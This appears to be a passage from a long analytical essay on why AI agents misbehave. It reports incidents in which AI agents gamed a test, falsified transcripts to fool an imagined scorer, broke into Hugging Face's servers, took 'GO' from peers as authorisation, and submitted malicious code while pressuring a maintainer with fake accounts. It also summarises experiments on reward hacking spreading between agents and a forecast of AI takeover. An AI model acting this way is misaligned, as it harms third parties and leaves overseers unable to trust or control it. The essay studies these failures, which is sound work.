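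He predicts that unassisted performance will fall while output holds steady, a prediction others can check. He doesn't report any measurements of this gap, so for now the index is as much a test of his argument as a remedy. The index is also a proxy, and staff who knew the date of the test could prepare for it, so an office would learn more by switching the system off on an ordinary day without notice.

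### Distorted intelligence

The economist Daron Acemoglu attributes the harm to a more familiar fault, which is that the systems work badly. *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu, 2026) argues that AI companies train their models to maximise measures such as user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark scores. Because these measures are imperfect, the models learn to cheat, flatter people and give wrong answers with confidence. This part of his argument resembles Christiano's account of measurable targets.

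Acemoglu also suggests how the fault spreads within a model. A company that wants better legal work usually retrains its general model instead of building a separate legal program. Retraining adjusts weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) that also affect everything else the model does. He suspects that each round fits the model too closely to one measure and distorts it elsewhere, often in unforeseeable ways. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and presents it as a possibility, because the models are too complex and opaque for anyone to be sure.

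If this view is right, failures should become more common and more varied as companies add training targets, and a model trained for one job should fail less often. An influence-seeking model should instead fail rarely while people can still correct it, and its failures should tend to leave it with more access or resources. A laboratory could begin to test which explanation is right by training copies of one model on one, five and twenty targets, then comparing how they behave on unrelated tasks.

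Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if people train and monitor them better. His view depends heavily on that condition, and Christiano argued that people would find both tasks progressively harder. A lack of evidence that well-monitored models will escape control does little to show whether companies will monitor them well. Acemoglu compares today's leading models to cars with impressive engines but faulty steering and brakes, which nobody should rely on until they are roadworthy.

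He proposes confining models to clearly defined domains, such as legal work, and training them on simpler measures that are harder to game. Using simpler measures seems to conflict with Manheim's advice to combine measures, and with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that a machine can deplete whatever its objective omits, because a simpler measure omits more. But a program that only checks leases for missing clauses has little power to deplete anything, so a simple measure may be good enough for it. Using simple measures without narrowing the tasks could make matters worse. Hubinger and colleagues also suggested training many narrow systems, but their aim was to make inner planners less likely.

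The economist Joshua Gans objected to the confinement. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), he argued that such a policy in the past would have kept AI out of most people's lives, and that it would leave experiments to a few. He preferred to deal with problems as they appear, since people have learned to live with other people's distortions. He had sounded less confident that August, when he wrote in *It's worse* (2026) that he had long favoured waiting for evidence of serious harm, that the Hugging Face incident was such evidence, and that there were no good options for dealing with it. Learning from failures works only while they stay small enough to survive, and whether Perlman or Hartzog and Silbey are right depends on the same condition.

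Acemoglu also asks whose objectives a well-behaved model would serve. The leaders of AI companies have different interests from most workers, so a model could do exactly what its makers want and still harm everyone else. Better metrics would not solve that problem, which he thinks needs a different response.

### Time to adjust

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society a great deal, but in the way that electricity and the internet did. They reject the view of AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They expect organisations to take decades to reorganise their work around AI, and to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In their view, a system that followed instructions too literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with a major one.

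On this view, failures should appear early and be small, and people should be able to fix them with familiar safeguards such as audits, limited permissions and monitoring. The remedy is to make institutions more resilient, so that they can absorb mistakes of any origin, rather than rely entirely on giving AI the right goals. The argument works well for clumsy systems like the boat-racing agent but less well for the kind Christiano described, since a system that behaved well to gain responsibility would do all the minor jobs properly.

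This view also assumes that harm follows adoption. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take recent incidents seriously enough to call them losses of control, and look for a middle ground between security specialists and AI safety researchers. But slow adoption by customers does not protect against agents that cause damage while their developer is still testing them, though limited permissions and good monitoring might.

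Slow adoption helps most when people can see what is going wrong. If Šucha is right, a ministry that took twenty years to adopt AI would have twenty years to respond, but would see steady output throughout. The slow pace might even make the loss harder to notice, because no staff would remember a sudden change.

Some people who reject the picture of AI as a separate species also reject the comparison with electricity. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* argues that large models will have very different effects from steam or electricity, and that earlier inventions for organising and passing on knowledge are a better guide. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi take a similar view in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), and call it a scandal that a 1990s dream of machines with their own interests and goals still shapes the debate. The choice of comparison affects what one expects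 to break, because a new source of power mainly changes how people produce things, while a new way of handling knowledge acts directly on courts, universities and the press.

### A bad metric or an unintended goal?

Gans objected that Acemoglu had offered a false choice, because an intelligence could be "super AND distorted". AI safety's traditional concern had been that a powerful machine would pursue a badly specified target. Acemoglu had argued that people confuse intelligence with goal-driven behaviour, which plants and insects also show. He may be right about intelligence, but the goals remain, since even a headless frog could pass James's test.

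"Bad metric" describes what the trainers rewarded, and "unintended goal" describes what the trained system pursues. A bad metric can cause an unintended goal, but either can occur without the other. The boat agent had only a bad metric, and the CoinRun agent had only an unintended goal. The imagined tax system may have neither, so Hartzog and Silbey's objection to it would still apply however much its training improved.

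The two explanations can both be right about where a behaviour came from, but they differ on what will happen once someone corrects the metric. Suppose that an agent learned to cheat because its training rewarded finished tasks without checking how it finished them. If the cheating depends only on the reward, the agent should stop when cheating is no longer rewarded. But if training has left it with a lasting tendency to get past obstacles by any means, it may go on cheating where it gains nothing, and a better metric for the next model will not fix the existing one. Acemoglu's own account allows for this, because a distortion that spreads through a model's weights outlasts the measure that caused it.

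Such a tendency could still fall well short of a steady aim. The finding that models' errors are often incoherent supports Acemoglu's account of brittle systems more than the idea of systems that scheme over long periods. To tell which kind of system they have, developers would need to observe it when cheating would gain it nothing, then block its usual methods and see whether it looks for new ones.

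## What OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI accidentally ran something close to that trial. It wiped a message board that AI agents under test had been using without permission, and within two days other agents had set up a new one. They used it to organise an attempt to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, but none of this improved their scores.

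Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which record what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked.

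### From a request for a file to an intrusion

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a data file it could not reach. It left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Other agents came across such notes and added their own, although OpenAI had intended most agents to work alone. Some agents also found ways onto the internet from tests that were supposed to be cut off from it.

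OpenAI's staff saw signs of this several times. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led security staff to the board again, and they advised that the test then running could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store, and the next day investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which also erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, neither the board's existence nor its significance was clear to the leaders of this response. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Staff had noticed the agents communicating at least twice, so the failure was mainly in not informing the people who decided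 whether to restart.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 security problems. In each problem, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some of the problems are probably impossible to solve, though their makers did not intend this. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

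On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its problem was impossible and left a request for help in the rebuilt store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any problem without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI checked only whether the flag was right. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that a scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. After that, they worked mostly on fooling this transcript check, which did not exist.

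The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping to find records of other test runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online. On 11 July agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. They ran commands on 41 servers and copied some private data, including four collections of the company's code. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

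Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the breach with its agents until 20 July.

### Coordinators, volunteers and refusals

On the morning of 9 July, another agent found the board. It had the same problem as the board's founder but a much larger computing budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent became the main coordinator. It assigned other agents to replace the programs under test with easier ones, falsify transcripts and interfere with the scoring. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it.

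The agents posted words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from acting, and some began to sign their messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another. These arrangements often failed. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Others ignored requests to pause or overwrote their peers' work. By 13 July agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, but they had not found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

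Some experiments required a group. An agent could not see how OpenAI scored its answer, because its run ended when it submitted one, but it could leave behind a program to report on the scoring to the others. Doing so didn't benefit the agent and could spoil its own result. Agents recruiting volunteers therefore looked for others that had little computing budget left, or that had already seen a flag they were not supposed to have and so expected to fail anyway. One agent agreed to try something that might crash it, announced the attempt and never posted again. Another had a very large budget left and hesitated to end its run early for the team. Its peers urged it on, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

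In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that one popular account made the agents sound too human by saying they "sacrificed themselves". Each agent risked only a test score and the rest of its run.

A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face's servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another agent continued with the intrusion but avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines. A third asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering.

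Such restraint was rare. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents established on the board when the intrusion took off joined in, although they often wrote that what they were doing was out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI identified four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on goals from one another. To find out where these patterns came from, it used monitors improved with hindsight to search the reasoning its models had written during training.

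It found that cheating had increased over the training that produced the internal model, and that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. For example, one agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received its reward. Another agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and also received its reward.

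Agents probed their surroundings for unintended tools more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI teaches some agents to divide up work through an official messaging tool, and believes they carried the habit over to tasks without that tool.

These findings are consistent with rewarded cheating growing into a general tendency, as Acemoglu's idea of distorted intelligence would also predict, but they do not prove it. The model became more capable throughout its training, and a more capable model might find more ways to cheat even without ever being rewarded for it. A better test would be to train a second copy without the faulty tasks and give both copies the same impossible problems.

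The evidence on persistence is more direct. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 problems. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved problem was nearly fifty times as likely to come up as a solved one. Part of this gap arises simply because an agent that solves its problem submits the answer and leaves. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to join the board when it allowed them more reasoning. Agents rarely gave up, and they strayed further from the methods they were supposed to use the longer they worked.

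The wording of the task might also have encouraged this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. So the agents had not misunderstood what OpenAI wanted.

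### A shared goal, a means to a pass, or imitation

The agents may have acquired a new goal of helping their group. They may also have been looking for any way to pass the test OpenAI had assigned, or copying what their peers did. Each explanation accounts for some of the facts, and all three can be partly true.

Most of what the agents wrote supports the explanation that they were trying to pass the test. Of 100 agents that joined the intrusion during the hour when recruitment peaked, 97 mentioned wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. OpenAI emphasised the search for solutions, whereas the outside investigators told Forlini that the agents attacked mainly to learn how to trick the scorer. Either would have helped the agents pass. The coordinator also seems to have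 lost interest in Hugging Face when other agents found no link between its computers and the test, though its transcript ends soon afterwards.

One agent's change of mind supports the same conclusion. The agent had come up with the idea of leaving programs behind to report on the scoring, and had prepared an ambitious one. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that the program had less than a 5 per cent chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20 per cent chance of doing harm. It deleted the program and protected its own score.

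The volunteers are harder to explain in this way. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and wrecking its own run would raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. An agent that cared only about its own score would refuse, but one that counted every agent's score equally would accept, since it would give up 0.02 of an expected pass to gain the group one expected pass. Several agents reasoned much like the second one, which is the best evidence for a shared goal. But many of them thought they had already failed, and others were under pressure from recruiters. An agent trained to do what its collaborators ask might volunteer without caring how the others scored.

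OpenAI describes a case in which another agent's influence is easier to isolate. An agent wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noted that its instructions did not cover this, and paused. Another agent then posted the word GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. The task had not changed, and the other agent had no authority to give permission. The dropped plan to email a dataset's owner shows that peers could restrain an agent as well as encourage it. Other researchers have since run experiments on whether cheating spreads between agents.

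Imitation cannot explain how the board began, though, because the agent that started it did not know of any other board. Agents can also behave alike without copying one another, since most of them were running on the same model. Two agents independently had the idea of giving themselves a mailbox on the board, about five hours apart. Later, another agent saw a mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention.

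The facts best fit agents that wanted to pass and easily took direction from one another. Scott Alexander had suggested something similar in July in *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that training AI on tasks gives it goals at several levels: to succeed at the current task, to repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and to gain abilities that make success more likely in general. The third kind of goal would explain why 66 of the 100 recruits mentioned credentials or other shared resources, since seeking such resources is an instrumental goal in Omohundro's sense.

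Wanting to pass by any means is still an unintended goal. OpenAI had asked the agents to demonstrate a skill, and they spent days trying to look as if they had. Training had rewarded them for success, as it had the boat agent, but they were now taking a test, so no reward was adjusting their behaviour during the incident. When one method failed they tried others, which is the behaviour James used to distinguish Romeo from the iron filings. The incident is therefore better evidence of persistent aims in trained systems than either the boat race or CoinRun. It is weak evidence for the patient influence-seeker that Christiano described, which would have been unlikely to crash a server and draw attention to itself.

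### How much the outside investigators could see

An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted the 100 recruits' motives, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check its work carefully. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used the model for most of their analysis because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads). It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. Some of those agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. They could not test the internal model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

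OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It could remove non-public information from the text, and it let the investigators quote at most thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning. The investigators took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some judgement calls, but they stood by their conclusions.

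The inquiry covered events only up to 13 July, which is its most important limitation for judging the agents' goals. Over the next six days, agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems. In a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the software store. If the group had developed a goal that outlasted the original test, evidence of it would most likely come from those days. The inquiry also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so the account of what training rewarded is OpenAI's own and was not independently checked by the inquiry.

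### The production setup and Cotra's assessment

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI gives to customers. This is evidence against the agents having a fixed goal that they pursue everywhere, unless they were hiding it. That seems unlikely, because they wrote openly about cheating and rarely about avoiding detection by people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that goals which appear only in some contexts, such as a strong drive for reward, can also be dangerous.

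The reduction was a hundredfold, but OpenAI called these experiments preliminary. If the reduction had applied equally to all 700 intruders, about seven would have remained. Seven might have been too few to sustain the intrusion, though it took only one agent to start the board and one to find the credentials.

Cotra gave her own assessment in late August, speaking for herself and not for METR or her fellow investigators. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, beginning with the AI company itself. The earlier cases mostly involved single agents tampering with a test or looking up answers, while this one involved more than a thousand agents on projects that outlasted individual runs. She thought that by about the end of February 2027, leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an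 AI company, and that another jump of the same size in their cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could give them the motive.

Cotra's "more than halfway" is an impression, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. The incident supports her view of what agents can do better than her view of what they might come to want, because nearly everything these agents did was aimed at passing a test. She accepted that they had not tried very hard to be stealthy, but pointed out that the methods they developed to deceive an automated scorer had also altered the transcripts she and her colleagues were reading. Agents with a reason to deceive people could use the same methods.

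## What experiments show about goals nobody assigned

OpenAI's agents left a long record of what they did to Hugging Face, but nobody can rerun those days in July with one rule or message changed. Experiments can change one thing at a time, which helps to separate explanations of misconduct that look alike in a transcript. A system pursuing a goal should look for another route when its usual one is blocked, while a system acting out of habit should repeat the behaviour even where it no longer works. If the misconduct comes from an error, correcting the error should end it.

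### An agent that learned to plan

Hubinger and colleagues' theory requires that training can produce a network that does its own searching. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of search in an agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish, so planning ahead helps. Nobody had built the agent to plan, and it lacked the separate component that some game-playing programs use to predict where each move will lead. Earlier researchers had noticed that it solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute, but a large stock of learned rules of thumb might also have produced that result.

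Bush and colleagues read the network's internal activity with linear probes, which are simple classifiers. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later and from which side. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network itself had computed the information behind the predictions. Drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some puzzles the agent seemed to try an obvious route, find that it would not work and replace it with a longer one. The arrows became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five turns before its first move.

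To test whether the arrows influenced what the agent did or were only a by-product, the researchers edited them. They made 200 puzzles in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the squares on the short path as ones the agent would never enter, and the first square of the long path as the agent's next step. The agent took the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they edited. Random changes of the same size had this effect about 30 per cent of the time. Edits to the routes planned for boxes worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random changes.

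The agent also drew up routes in kinds of puzzle it had never trained on, including ones with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared. The arrows became readable at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra time. All this is good evidence of planning, much stronger than an observer could get by watching the agent play.

The Sokoban agent planned to put boxes on targets, as its trainers wanted, so its planning is not evidence of an unintended goal. CoinRun did produce an unintended goal, but without any sign of planning. The Sokoban agent also meets only part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, which requires an objective represented inside the network. The probes detected plans, and signs that the agent was improving them, but no separate standard that it used to score them.

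The method worked partly because a grid makes it easy to guess what a plan would look like, and a language model answering emails has no such grid. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but they left open whether a generic agent could learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A good planner with the wrong goal should err in the same direction every time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this idea to measure how goal-directed AI failures are. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into bias, which is how far its average result lies from the right one, and variance, which is how much its results differ from one another.

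Imagine two purchasing programs that should each order ten crates of paper a week. Over four weeks the first orders 12, 14, 12 and 14 crates, and the second orders 8, 14, 8 and 14. Both are wrong by two crates in half the weeks and by four in the other half, so both have an average squared error of 10. The formula

error = bias² + variance

divides that error very differently. The first program orders 13 crates on average, which is three too many, so its squared bias is 9. Each of its orders is one crate away from its own average, so its variance is 1. The second program orders 11 on average, which gives a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0.1 for the first program, which looks as though it is building up a stockpile, and 0.9 for the second, which looks merely erratic.

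The two programs also need different fixes. If each program averaged two independent attempts before ordering, its variance would halve and its bias would stay the same. The first program's error would fall only from 10 to 9.5, while the second's would fall from 10 to 5.5. Hägele and colleagues saw this pattern when they averaged answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to science questions. But they pointed out that averaging is seldom practical for a system acting in the world, which usually can't undo an attempt and try again.

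The researchers tested o4-mini, o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and the Qwen3 family of open models on tasks that included science questions and programming, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. This was only partly because hard questions take longer. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

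Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy.

The trend was clearer in an artificial task that tested Hubinger and colleagues' idea more directly. Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate, step by step, a program searching for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. Larger networks did better, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. A survey found a similar trend. One group of people ranked various AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those judged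 more intelligent also tended to be judged less coherent, but that may reflect how people think of intelligence more than how intelligent systems behave.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements support this for the tasks they chose, which had clear right answers that matched what the models' trainers wanted. They acknowledge that bias could dominate as models improve if the training objective is wrong. For example, a better-trained boat in CoastRunners would circle the lagoon more reliably. The study is therefore only weak evidence against the view that measurable targets cause the harm.

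A biased error does not always indicate a goal. Bathroom scales that always read two kilos too heavy are consistently wrong but have no goal. Variance can also conceal an aim. A burglar who tries a different window every night has the same aim each time, and a model that cheats only when it predicts that nobody is checking will look erratic if its predictions change between attempts. Bias and variance describe outcomes, so one can infer an aim from them only if one knows which outcome the system would be aiming for.

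Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They argue that almost none of the ways a complicated system could move from one state to the next steadily optimise a fixed objective. This argument has the same weakness as the counting argument for schemers, because training does not pick systems at random. Training produced a planner in Sokoban, however rare planners may be among possible systems.

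### Cheating that spreads between agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board, a test that many of them could not pass, and in most cases a model trained to work with others. It is hard to tell from the incident how much each mattered. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) isolated one possible cause, seeing another agent cheat. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents in total, recording each experiment's design and predictions before running it.

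Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could respond honestly by reporting the fault or submitting a correct program that failed the test, or it could cheat by writing a program that gave the wrong answer the test required.

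Seven per cent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then formed teams whose members could read one another's earlier programs in a shared record, which labelled every program that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Because these agents were reading the work of live teammates, the two groups may have differed in other ways, so Vaid planted cheats in the record in later experiments. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9 to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1.

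The 44 per cent is surprisingly high for agents that had seen nobody cheat. Vaid traced such cases to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents in teams with an empty record and without this sentence cheated in 4 of 68 cases.

Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34 per cent) cheated anyway. Other agents can still learn from a rejected program how to pass the test. Warnings worked better when the cheat had not already been accepted. After an honest agent named the faulty test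 and the rule in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one already marked as accepted in the record.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the programs of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Some of this gap could come from differences between problems, since agents and their neighbours would both cheat more on problems where cheating was easy, so the experiments that changed only a label or a sentence are better evidence of cause. After three further rounds, cheating in the networks reached 30 per cent when the planted honest agents stayed silent and 12 per cent when they posted warnings.

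If the agents had picked up a lasting aim from one another, it should have carried over to new work. When the same agent went on to a second problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents that tackled a second problem followed the rule. The extra cheating mostly depended on what was in the current conversation, which fits a local norm or a borrowed technique better than a new goal.

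The agents might instead have wanted to pass all along and learned from the record how to cheat, or that they could get away with it. When Vaid added a note that the visible test was faulty, copying fell from 86 to 44 per cent in GPT-4.1 and from 61 to 32 per cent in GPT-5.6 Terra. The cheat would still have passed, so agents that cared only about passing should have ignored the note. Some of them had probably taken the faulty test as evidence of what people wanted. That explanation works less well for GPT-5.6 Luna, which still copied the cheat 81 per cent of the time, down from 95.

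Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Every problem was a programming task with one faulty test, Vaid usually planted the first cheat, and about four fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The results therefore do not show the rate at which cheating would spread through an ordinary office.

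These results matter for institutions because this kind of spread can happen without any hidden purpose. If a tax office gave its agents a shared file of approved work, one bad decision that passed an automated check could become the model for many others. Removing the decision from the file might work better than marking it as rejected, though Vaid has not tested that.

None of these experiments changed the models' weights. A tendency learned in training could last longer, because it would be present in every new conversation. Vaid cites several studies suggesting that reward hacking learned in training can spread to unrelated tasks, including *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). Such spread would be better evidence of a lasting tendency, but that tendency could still be a general habit of cutting corners rather than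 an aim.

### An attack that continued after correction

The behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 in a July 2026 test is harder to explain as copying. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether the model could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

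The model had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If it had simply been mistaken, telling it the truth should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident with a simulated internet. On long tasks, a model's working record is periodically condensed into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue.

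After about four additions, the model, when asked, usually said that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every trial. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent, but the instruction clearly made a large difference.

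The most likely explanation for this behaviour is that the model was trying to finish its task, and that information about harm restrained it much less than an explicit order did. A simple factual error can't account for the behaviour, because correcting the facts changed the model's answers but not its actions. A fixed habit of attacking doesn't fit well either, since a direct instruction usually stopped the model. However, the replay started with an attack already under way, so it may also have measured how readily the model abandons a plan it has begun.

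The model's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. In 90 per cent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12 per cent, it treated the date, 2026, as suspicious, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such arguments, so a lack of ability was not the cause.

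In Hägele and colleagues' terms, these mistakes look like bias, not variance. Järviniemi and colleagues call them a form of "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured whatever conclusions helped a model complete its tasks. They lacked detailed information about the training, so this remains a hypothesis. One test would be to give the model a task it could complete only if its target were real. If it then argued badly that a simulated target was real, its mistakes would depend on what the task required. If it still called everything simulated, it might just have a general tendency to judge its surroundings simulated.

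### Newer models and awareness of tests

To find out whether other models would do the same, AISI tested Mythos 5 and seven others in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. The newer Anthropic models did so in 0 to 1 per cent, but the rate rose across three successive OpenAI models, from 0 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

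Even that improvement is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of its runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as people intend. The newer Anthropic models considered this much more often, and may have behaved well for that reason. In a simulated replay of a different Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic also found that two of its newer models did harm less often, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent is uncertain for a similar reason, since the model stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful with a real target, although the attacks broke its instructions either way.

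When the newer Anthropic models did not attack, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore less reassuring, because the model might attack if the obstacles were smaller. In one run, Mythos 5 seemed to be looking for a way around the obstacles. It found that it could not send email and that a captcha prevented it from opening an account with the software-sharing site GitHub, then reasoned that its plan could work only if the project happened to publish a new release.

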